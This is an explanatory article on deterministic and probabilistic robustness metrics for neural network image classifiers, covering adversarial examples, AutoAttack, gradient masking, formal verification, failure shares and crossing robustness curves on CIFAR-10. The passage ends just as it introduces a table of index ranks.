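# Deterministic and probabilistic robustness metrics for neural networks: why they disagree and what each one measures

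## Perturbed inputs and the share of them a network gets wrong

Robustness is the degree to which a neural network keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. Researchers measure it in two main ways. A deterministic metric records whether any small change to an input, however unusual, makes the network err. A probabilistic metric records how often a small random change does so. The same network can score near 0% on the first and near 100% on the second, and the two metrics can rank a set of networks differently. Both scores come from the share of slightly changed copies of an input that the network gets wrong.

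### Classifiers and test accuracy

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Researchers often test classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

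A classifier's test accuracy is the share of labelled images it classifies correctly, measured on images that were not used in its training. It estimates the probability that the network correctly labels a new image from the same source. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) stresses that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated draws of the test set equals the true probability, and that standard inequalities bound its likely error. With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.

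All of this applies only to the original images, not to copies with each pixel value slightly raised or lowered.

### The perturbation ball

A perturbation δ of a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, one to add to each colour value. Calling it small requires a norm, a rule that turns the list into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an ℓ∞ limit as modelling many tiny changes at once and an ℓ2 limit as restricting their combined size.

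The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. Shifting every value in the image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Shifting a single value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 in both norms, which makes it the larger perturbation under ℓ∞ but the smaller one under ℓ2.

The perturbation ball around x is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance of x, the radius ε, under the chosen norm. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR images. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so at this radius every value may rise or fall by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The "ball" is a box with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in the image. Each value has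 17 options, so unless some values are close to 0 or 255, the ball contains 17³⁰⁷² different images, or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

An adversarial example is a misclassified input in the perturbation ball of a correctly classified original. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term. In its experiments on handwritten digits, small computed perturbations caused more errors than much larger random noise, which is the puzzle behind the two kinds of metric. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

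*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) distinguishes three common definitions of an adversarial input. A perturbed copy may count as adversarial if the network's answer differs from its answer on the original, from the original's true label, or from the copy's own true label. The first two definitions coincide when the network classifies the original correctly. The third differs from the second only if the perturbation changes the true label, for example from cat to truck, and researchers choose small radii to avoid this.

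Since nobody can search the ball exhaustively, an attack uses the network's own gradients. Training relies on a loss function L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label, and calculus shows which way to move each pixel to make the loss grow fastest. The fast gradient sign method, which goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step:

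x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The fast gradient sign method changes every colour value by the full radius in one step, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the input back within the radius whenever a step goes beyond it.

Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example in their ball. An attack can prove that an input has an adversarial example by finding one, but its failure doesn't prove that none exists, because a better attack might find one. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, Salvatore and colleagues report 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. Here the bound is exact, because the attacks found an adversarial example for every test image that the network had classified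 correctly.

### Two ways to train against perturbations

In adversarial training, the network learns from perturbed inputs that an attack has found. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two layers. The inner layer finds the perturbation in the ball with the highest loss, and the outer layer adjusts the network's parameters θ to make that highest loss small on average:

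minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Corruption training, a name that Wang and colleagues use, replaces the inner maximum with an average over random perturbations:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ average over random δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, one random perturbation per image and training step is enough, so corruption training adds almost no training time. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed corruption training and adversarial training on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. One pass through the training data took 3 seconds with corruption training, the same as ordinary training, and 30 seconds with adversarial training by projected gradient descent. The two objectives differ only in that adversarial training uses the maximum loss over perturbations where corruption training uses the average, and the deterministic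 and probabilistic metrics differ in the same way.

### The failure share

Knowing whether an adversarial example exists in the ball around a point does not tell us how many perturbations of that point succeed. Olivier and Raj (2022) make this criticism of accuracy under attack in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*.

To count them, fix an input x with true label y, and fix a perturbation distribution, the rule for drawing random copies x′ from the ball. The usual choice is uniform, with no part of the ball likelier than another of equal volume. The failure share of x is the probability that the network gets such a copy wrong:

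p(x) = Pr[ h(x′) ≠ y ]

If p(x) = 0.02, two random copies in a hundred get the wrong label on average. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call p(x) the local probability of error, and Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, describes it as the proportion of adversarial examples in the ball. Other papers, including *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), report 1 − p(x) and call it "probabilistic robustness".

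Some definitions, including Zhao's, compare the network's prediction on the perturbed copy with its prediction on the original, not with the true label. Under these definitions, a network that labels every image a truck is perfectly robust. If the formula uses the true label instead, an image that the network misclassifies even without perturbation usually has a failure share close to 1.

Each input has its own p(x), so a test set of 10,000 images gives 10,000 failure shares. Three of the main metrics summarize the histogram of these shares.

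| Metric | In terms of p(x) |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | share of inputs with p(x) = 0 |
| Threshold robustness at tolerance κ | share of inputs with p(x) ≤ κ |
| Noisy accuracy | 1 minus the mean of p(x) |

Noisy accuracy is the chance that the network correctly labels a randomly perturbed copy of a random input. The tolerance κ is the largest share of perturbed copies that the network can mislabel and still count as robust.

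### Does p(x) = 0 mean that no adversarial example exists?

The first row of the table needs an argument, since a possible event can have probability zero. Define the margin as the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the true label. If the margin is positive at some point of the ball, the network errs there outright. An ordinary neural network's scores vary continuously with the input, so the margin is also positive in a small region around that point. This region overlaps the ball in a set of positive volume, even when the point lies on the ball's surface, where attacks often end up. A uniform draw from the ball lands in that set with positive probability, so one outright error anywhere in the ball makes p(x) greater than zero.

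The exceptions are ties, points where a wrong label's score equals the true label's. They lie on the decision boundary, and *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) treats them as a null set, meaning that a random draw has zero probability of landing on one. If the ball just touches the boundary, the point of contact may count as an adversarial example under a strict reading, even though p(x) is still 0. The argument also holds only if the perturbation distribution covers the whole ball, because p(x) does not include errors in regions that are never sampled.

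Continuity is essential here, as a toy classifier in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) shows. The classifier sorts numbers into positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A random real number is irrational with probability 1, so random testing never catches an error. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so adversarial examples are everywhere. A network with continuous scores cannot produce this pattern through outright errors.

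The share of perturbed inputs that a network gets wrong can be positive but minute. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that adversarial examples can occupy sets whose volume is exponentially small. A failure share of 10⁻⁵⁰ lowers robust accuracy as much as a share of 0.5, but no feasible number of random draws would distinguish the smaller share from zero.

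### Where the definitions came from

Early measures were based on distance. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) defined the pointwise robustness of an input as the distance to its nearest adversarial example. They then measured how often that distance falls within a chosen limit, and its average when it does. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used the probability of an error under random perturbation, with a value of exactly zero as the counterpart of a formally verified network. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) used random pairs of nearby inputs instead of the ball around one input at a time, and required the network's outputs to stay close for nearly all such pairs. They considered worst-case definitions too strong for inputs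 that no adversary has chosen.

### Two networks, one distribution each

Suppose network A has a failure share of 0.02 on every input, while network B has a failure share of 0 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10%.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| Noisy accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| Threshold robustness, κ = 0.05 | 100% | 90% |
| Threshold robustness, κ = 0.01 | 0% | 90% |

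B's mean failure share is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so its noisy accuracy is 95%. The metrics disagree even though every number in the table is correct. B has higher robust accuracy because most of its inputs have no failures. A has higher noisy accuracy because its failures, though present around every input, are rare. Which network has higher threshold robustness depends on whether κ is above or below 0.02.

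Plotting threshold robustness against κ, from 0 to 1, gives the cumulative distribution of p(x), which contains the whole histogram. A single score captures only one feature of this curve. Robust accuracy is its height at κ = 0, and the mean failure share is the area between the curve and the 100% line. A's curve stays at 0% until κ = 0.02 and then jumps to 100%, so its mean failure share is 0.02. B's curve stays at 90% until κ = 0.5 and then jumps to 100%, so its mean failure share is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

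Which network is better depends on where the perturbations come from. An attacker who can find the errors can make A fail on any input, but can make B fail on only a tenth of inputs. Sensor noise that matched the perturbation distribution would cause errors in B two and a half times as often as in A.

Wang and colleagues give a medical example of the contrast, with two networks that diagnose disease from scans. The first is adversarially robust on 80% of scans but often fooled by random noise on the rest. The second withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is adversarially robust on far fewer scans. They prefer the second for noisy equipment, but don't state precisely when it would be more accurate. The first network's accuracy under random noise is at least 80%, and it falls below 95% only if noise fools the network more than 25% of the time, on average, on the remaining scans.

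Real networks need not resemble either A or B. Wang and colleagues observe that a small group of inputs with large failure shares typically dominates the average, while most inputs have very small ones. If 95% of inputs have a failure share of one in a million and the other 5% have a failure share of 0.5, the network's noisy accuracy is 97.5%, but its robust accuracy is 0% because it gets at least one perturbed version of every input wrong.

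## Deterministic metrics: does any harmful perturbation exist?

For most networks, researchers can only find an upper bound on robust accuracy with an attack and a lower bound with a proof method. Most published "robustness" scores are one of these two bounds.

### Definitions and denominators

Take N test inputs, of which the network classifies M correctly before any perturbation.

| Quantity | Formula | Denominator |
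|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | (inputs with h(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball) / N | all inputs |
| Minimum adversarial distance | d*(x) = smallest ‖δ‖ with h(x + δ) ≠ y | none, since each input has its own value |
| Attacked accuracy | (correctly classified inputs on which the attack fails) / N | all inputs |
| Attack success rate | (correctly classified inputs on which the attack succeeds) / M | correctly classified inputs |
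| Certified accuracy | (inputs with a proof that h(x′) = y throughout the ball) / N | all inputs |

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of inputs with d*(x) > ε (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*). An input that the network already misclassifies has d*(x) = 0. The distances for all inputs therefore give robust accuracy at every radius, which is called the robustness curve. The curves of two networks can cross.

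The distance d*(x) usually has to be bounded from above and below too. Any adversarial example an attack finds gives an upper bound. For the lower bound, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, search for the largest radius at which software can still prove the prediction correct. The two bounds meet in theory, but time and memory limits leave a gap.

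Reported averages and rates depend on which inputs they count. According to *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues), the average minimum distance normally covers only correctly classified inputs. A network that gets few images right, but by a wide margin, can therefore score well. Attack success rate has the same weakness. If an attack lowers one network's accuracy from 90% to 72% and another's from 50% to 45%, its success rate is 20% on the first and only 10% on the second, even though the second gets far fewer attacked images right.

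Papers use different names for robust accuracy, and Kielhöfer and colleagues list "astuteness", "adversarial accuracy" and "certified accuracy" among them. Bosman and colleagues point out that some papers also leave misclassified inputs out of the denominator, which would raise the first network's robust accuracy from 72% to 80%.

### The order of the three accuracies

A valid proof covers every point of the ball, so every certified input is robust. Every robust input in turn survives any attack, because there is nothing to find:

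certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

The inequalities hold only when the network, test inputs, norm and radius stay the same and the software is correct. In the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for programs that verify neural networks, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

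Researchers who certify networks use the fact that certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), for example, reports the score from a quick, weaker proof method alongside attacked accuracy, the upper limit on what a thorough method could certify.

Ladner and colleagues also give figures for real networks whose intervals overlap. The seven-layer networks come in an ordinary and a wide version, each trained separately for each radius. A verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It either proved an image robust, showed that it was not, or ran out of time. Counting the timeouts as robust, along with the certified images, gives the highest robust accuracy still possible.

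| Network and radius | Certified | Timed out | Robust accuracy is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2/255 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |
| Ordinary, 8/255 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% and 36.83% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% and 35.92% |

At 2/255 the ordinary network has the higher lower bound and the wide network has the higher upper bound. The ordinary network could be up to 12 points more robust or up to 8.6 points less robust. At 8/255 the ordinary network has the higher lower and upper bounds, but the intervals still overlap, so either network could be more robust there too.

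### How AutoAttack produces an upper bound

Most papers on adversarial training report attacked accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It has no settings to tune, which removes one common way of making a defence look good by accident. For each correctly classified image it can draw on:

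1. Projected gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, for 100 steps. The step size starts at twice the radius. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, and then resumes from the best point found.
2. The same procedure with a different loss, run separately towards each of nine wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 that means all of them.
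3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target labels.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 tries.

If any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example, the image counts as an error. Taking the worst case for each image matters because different attacks break different images. On one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% under the individual attacks, in the order above, and 29.35% under all four combined.

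Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published networks without random components. In all but one case, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, because the original attacks had missed adversarial examples. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

### Gradient masking

Many of those misses come from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attack little or no guidance although adversarial examples still exist. It can arise from something as trivial as the scale of the scores. Let z₁, z₂ and so on be the scores for the labels and p₁, p₂ and so on the probabilities that the network computes from them. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

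∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i, summing over the wrong labels i

When p_y is close to 1, every coefficient in this formula is close to 0. If there are two labels and the correct one scores 10 higher, the wrong label has a probability of about 0.00005, which is small but still gives a usable gradient. Multiplying all scores by 20 increases the lead to 200 and reduces the wrong label's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then vanishes and the attack has no direction to follow. But the scaling doesn't change which score is highest, so the network gives every input the same label as before and its robust accuracy is unchanged.

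Croce and Hein found this effect in a published defence. Its gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work far better. Their alternative loss avoids the problem by dividing the margin by another difference between scores:

loss = (highest wrong score − score of y) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. On one defence, accuracy under Auto-PGD (the attack in step 1) was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0% with the new loss. Testing with cross-entropy alone would have made the defence look highly robust.

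The new loss doesn't always give the strongest attack, though. On another network it left accuracy at 32.34%, while the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it to 20.44% and FAB found no adversarial examples.

An attack score therefore partly measures the attack. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score can reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, partly allows for this by listing each defence's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack score (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). Mu and Lim also worry that after adversarial training, which uses an attack to train the network, attacked accuracy may depend on how the test attack relates to the training attack, and may not rank networks by their robust accuracy.

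### How verification produces a lower bound

Bound propagation follows the whole ball through the network at once. For example, suppose a toy network has a single input x, which a perturbation can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The right label's score is max(0, x + 2.5) and the wrong label's score is max(0, 2x). Functions of the form max(0, ·), called ReLUs, are the standard building block of the networks these tools handle.

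The crudest method computes a range for each score separately. The right label's score is between 1.5 and 3.5, and the wrong label's is between 0 and 2, so the method gives an upper bound of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on the margin. Because this bound is above zero, the method can't rule out an error and doesn't certify the input. But the network makes no errors here. The bound combines the highest wrong-label score, which occurs at x = 1, with the lowest right-label score, which occurs at x = −1, and no single input produces both.

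Linear bound propagation expresses its bounds in terms of x. Between −1 and 1, max(0, 2x) is at most x + 1, and the right label's score is x + 2.5. So the margin is at most (x + 1) − (x + 2.5) = −1.5, which proves that the input is safe. In a deep network, the linear bounds at each layer add some slack, and the final bound may again be too loose to prove safety.

Complete verifiers then take a ReLU whose input might be positive or negative, split the problem into those two cases, and compute new bounds for each. In each case that ReLU is exactly linear, so its slack disappears. The verifier keeps splitting until it has either proved every case or found a real adversarial example. Given unlimited time, this settles every input and gives the exact robust accuracy. However, the number of cases can double with each split, and Bosman and colleagues note that current verifiers don't scale to state-of-the-art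 networks.

A certified score therefore depends on how easy the network is to verify. For example, one VNN-COMP benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to have more ReLUs whose inputs can change sign within the ball, while still computing the same function. Robust accuracy stays the same, but the proof is harder, so a verifier with a time limit may certify fewer inputs. ReluSplitter can lower certified accuracy without changing any predictions, just as rescaling the scores can raise attacked accuracy.

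Researchers get high certified accuracy through certified training, which optimizes the network for tight bounds as well as correct answers. On easy data, the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from verification can be nearly equal. For one such network on handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.3, Croce and Hein report 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%.

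### CLEVER and other distance estimates

Before verifiers could handle networks of useful size, some researchers estimated the minimum adversarial distance instead. The best-known estimate is CLEVER, by Weng and colleagues, which Bosman and colleagues describe briefly. If the correct label's score leads by m, and that lead can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, then no adversarial example lies closer than m/L. Because L is hard to find, CLEVER measures gradients at random points near the input and estimates the largest one using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the sample misses a small steep region, L comes out too low and the distance too high. A CLEVER score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, and can't replace an attack or a proof.

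### Current scores on CIFAR-10

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack. It is a very large network, a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse. The 98 networks average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% accuracy under attack.

Certified scores are far lower. The best certified accuracy at 8/255 in the table above is 35.49%, and that network classifies only 57.19% of unperturbed images correctly. Other networks have higher certified accuracy at this radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) puts Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change with its input, clearly ahead of standard ReLU networks at 8/255.

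The 35.49% and 75.28% figures belong to different networks, so they are not the two ends of one interval. The certified network's robust accuracy is at most 36.83%, so its low score reflects real adversarial examples and not just a verifier that ran out of time. Only an upper bound is known for the RobustBench leader, whose robust accuracy may be close to 75%, though nobody can currently prove it.

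Results from the annual verification contest show roughly what current tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 contest had thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

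That 94% isn't a certified accuracy, since the organizers and contributors select the problems to suit the tools and the time limits. One benchmark uses aircraft collision warning networks with five inputs. The image benchmarks include CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and vision transformers with only two or three layers, at a radius of 1/255. The largest network, with 138 million parameters, appears in 18 problems, some of which allow changes to a single pixel.

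### Does label uncertainty cap robust accuracy?

Certified accuracy has risen slowly, and Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that part of the obstacle is in the data. Some images are ambiguous. A photograph that looks like a cat may in fact show a dog from behind, and no classifier can be right about both possibilities. The Bayes error is the error rate that remains even for the best possible classifier:

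β = average over x of [ 1 − highest P(y = k | x) over the labels k ]

Zhang and Sun argue that robustness makes the problem worse because every point in the ball around an image must take that image's label. Near the border between two classes, the balls around neighbouring images can overlap, which gives the same points conflicting labels. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each class's distribution over the ball, and they prove that doing so never lowers the Bayes error.

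To get a number, they need the distributions, which nobody knows for photographs. They therefore use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability at each known image and adds the bumps up. With only a few thousand images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the result is bound to depend heavily on the shape and width of the bumps.

The resulting ceiling on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 67.49% at a radius of 2/255. The ceiling falls as the radius grows, so it would have to be lower at 8/255. When Zhang and Sun wrote, the best certified accuracy they knew of was 62.84%, which is 4.65 percentage points below the 2/255 ceiling.

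Newer networks cast doubt on the 67.49% ceiling at 2/255. At that radius, the ordinary network in the table above has 66.04% certified accuracy, with 658 images undecided. If more than 145 of those are robust, its true robust accuracy exceeds the ceiling. The RobustBench leader has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a much larger radius. That figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so it can't refute the ceiling, but the ceiling can hold only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 779 of the 10,000 test images.

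The formula behind the 67.49% can also set the ceiling too low. It spreads each class outwards by one radius, then counts as lost any part of the spread-out data that is within another radius of a different class's spread-out data. Suppose two classes lie on a line with a gap of 2.5 radii between them. A classifier with its boundary in the middle of the gap has no adversarial examples, so its robust accuracy is 100%. But spreading the classes shrinks the gap to half a radius, so the formula counts the data near the edges as lost and gives a ceiling below 100%. The 67.49% therefore isn't a reliable limit on what a network can score on test images.

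The estimate of ambiguity also looks too high, at least for benchmark purposes. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 at 3.1% or more, while Bunzel lists a conventional classifier with an error rate of 0.5%. People disagree about many CIFAR-10 images, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that classifiers tend to err on the images that people find uncertain. But each test image has one fixed label, which networks can evidently learn to predict. Some ceiling below 100% probably exists, and it should fall as the radius grows and classes begin to overlap, though the evidence doesn't place it at 67%.

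### One bad point or a ball full of them

Robust accuracy does not depend on the share of an input's allowed perturbations that cause misclassification. Neither do its two bounds, because a single adversarial example is enough for an attack to succeed or to prevent a verifier from certifying the input.

The minimum adversarial distance gives more detail, but it doesn't measure how many perturbations cause errors. Suppose two images each have their nearest adversarial example 4/255 away, so both count as failures at a radius of 8/255. The misclassified region may be a thin sliver of the 8/255 ball around the first image but fill a large part of the ball around the second. Random perturbations within the ball will then almost never cause an error on the first image, but often will on the second.

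## How the radius, norm and attack change a deterministic ranking

Deterministic metrics can also disagree with each other. A ranking by robust accuracy depends on the radius and norm of the perturbation ball. It also depends on the attack, because most published scores are accuracies measured under a particular attack.

### How two robustness curves cross

A robustness curve, which gives robust accuracy at every radius, starts at the network's clean accuracy and drops each time the radius reaches the minimum adversarial distance of another image. Suppose networks P and Q both classify five test images correctly and have these minimum distances, in units of 1/255:

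| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 6.8 |
| Larger of the two | 5 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 8.2 |

At a radius of 4/255, P has 100% robust accuracy and Q has 60%. At 8/255, P has 0% and Q still has 60%. P is moderately robust on every image, while Q is very robust on three of the five images and hardly robust at all on the other two.

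Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the whole robustness curve. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed that the curves of real networks cross. They also found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences gave results for only one radius.

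Their CIFAR-10 comparison used small published networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Two of the training methods use margin regularization, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. Robust-loss training minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The table gives each network's accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack, with its rank in brackets.

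| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% (1) | 32% (3) | 8% (4) |
| Margin regularization plus adversarial training | 58% (2) | 37% (2) | 16% (2) |
| Robust-loss training | 57% (3) | 43% (1) | 27% (1) |
| Margin regularization for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% (4) | 26% (4) | 9% (3) |
| Standard training | 40% (5) | 1% (5) | 0% (5) |

Some of these swaps depend on small gaps, such as the one point between third and fourth place at 8/255. But adversarial training goes from 5 points ahead of robust-loss training at 1/255 to 19 points behind it at 8/255, a change far too large to be sampling error. The networks are small and old, and a stronger attack might lower some of the scores, so the table is a poor guide to today's best defences. It still shows a large reversal at radii that researchers use.

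In theory, the curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of radii with no values in common, there are data and a pair of classifiers for which the first classifier is better at every radius on one list and the second is better at every radius on the other. Their construction puts one class on the left of a line and the other on the right, with a wide gap between them. One classifier's boundary is near the left group and the other's is near the right group. Both classify every point correctly, but each classifier's curve depends only on the group near its boundary, so the points can be spaced to make the curves cross wherever required.

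Training for one radius may also change the curve's slope at that radius. In two of the networks that Risse and colleagues tested, on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, the slope changed at about 0.1, the training radius. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just past that radius, which improves the score at 0.1 without making the network much more robust at larger radii.

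### Changing the norm

For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the minimum distance has an exact formula. Göpfert and colleagues give it for three norms:

- ℓ1 distance = |w·x + b| / (largest absolute weight)
- ℓ2 distance = |w·x + b| / (Euclidean length of w)
- ℓ∞ distance = |w·x + b| / (sum of the absolute weights)

Switching norms multiplies all of a linear classifier's distances by the same constant, so its curve stretches or shrinks but keeps its shape. The constant differs between classifiers, so switching norms can reverse their ranking. Suppose one classifier has weights (3, 4) and a score of 10 at some input, while another has weights (5, 0) and a score of 9. The first is more robust in ℓ2, where their distances are 2 and 1.8, but the second is more robust in ℓ∞, where their distances are 10/7 (about 1.43) and 1.8.

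When the decision boundary is curved, the choice of norm can also change the shape of the curve of robust accuracy against radius. Göpfert and colleagues place points at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabola. Robust accuracy under ℓ2 drops from 100% to 0% at radius 1, but under ℓ1 or ℓ∞ it falls gradually, because the distances in those norms vary from point to point.

The ranking also changed with the norm in Risse and colleagues' experiments, which compared a network trained for an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 with one trained for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together. The ℓ2-trained network did better at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but the ℓ1- and ℓ∞-trained network did better at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the setting the ℓ2-trained network was trained for.

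Whether a radius is small also depends on the dataset. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes and found 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. When the radius reaches half this distance, the balls around these two images start to overlap, and no classifier can then be robust on both. This happens at about 34/255 for CIFAR-10, well above the usual 8/255, and at about 9/255 for the traffic signs. A radius of 0.3, which is common for digits, would therefore make no sense for the traffic signs.

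### Scoring the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require choosing a radius. AutoAttack only tests whether it can break an image at a given radius, so they use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. One of these, adapted from AutoAttack's projected gradient attack, shrinks the radius after each success, expands it after each failure, and keeps the closest adversarial example it finds. They run several such attacks, using up to 12,000 forward and backward passes through the network in total, and record the smallest distance found for each image.

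They then build a defence frontier, which is the curve of an imaginary network that does as well on each image as the best network in the pool. Its distance for an image is the largest that any network in the pool achieves. The Defense Optimality Index of a network f is

DOI(f) = area under f's robustness curve / area under the defence frontier

In the example above, the bottom row of the table is the frontier. Each image adds one fifth to the curve until the radius reaches that image's distance, so the area under a curve is the mean distance. P's index is 5.8/8.2, or 71%, and Q's is 6.8/8.2, or 83%.

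Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each. When they recomputed the AutoAttack ranking at a range of radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

Those counts somewhat overstate the instability. At the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 networks have accuracies under attack between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of one or two percentage points can move a network several places. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the standard radius, so most of the ℓ∞ reordering probably happens at smaller radii, where clean accuracy matters more.

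Still, some reversals are large. Network C8, trained against ℓ1 attacks, ranks 14th at the standard ℓ2 radius but third on the ℓ2 index. Network C19, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, scores higher than C8 at the standard radius (71.1% to 62.2%) but lower on the index (59.5 to 73.9). For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the index order matches the AutoAttack order at 8/255, except that network C6 rises from third to first and two neighbours swap places.

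The choice of norm changes the ranking more than the choice between the index and a fixed radius. The ℓ0 norm counts how many input values change, whatever the size of the changes. These are the index ranks of four of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

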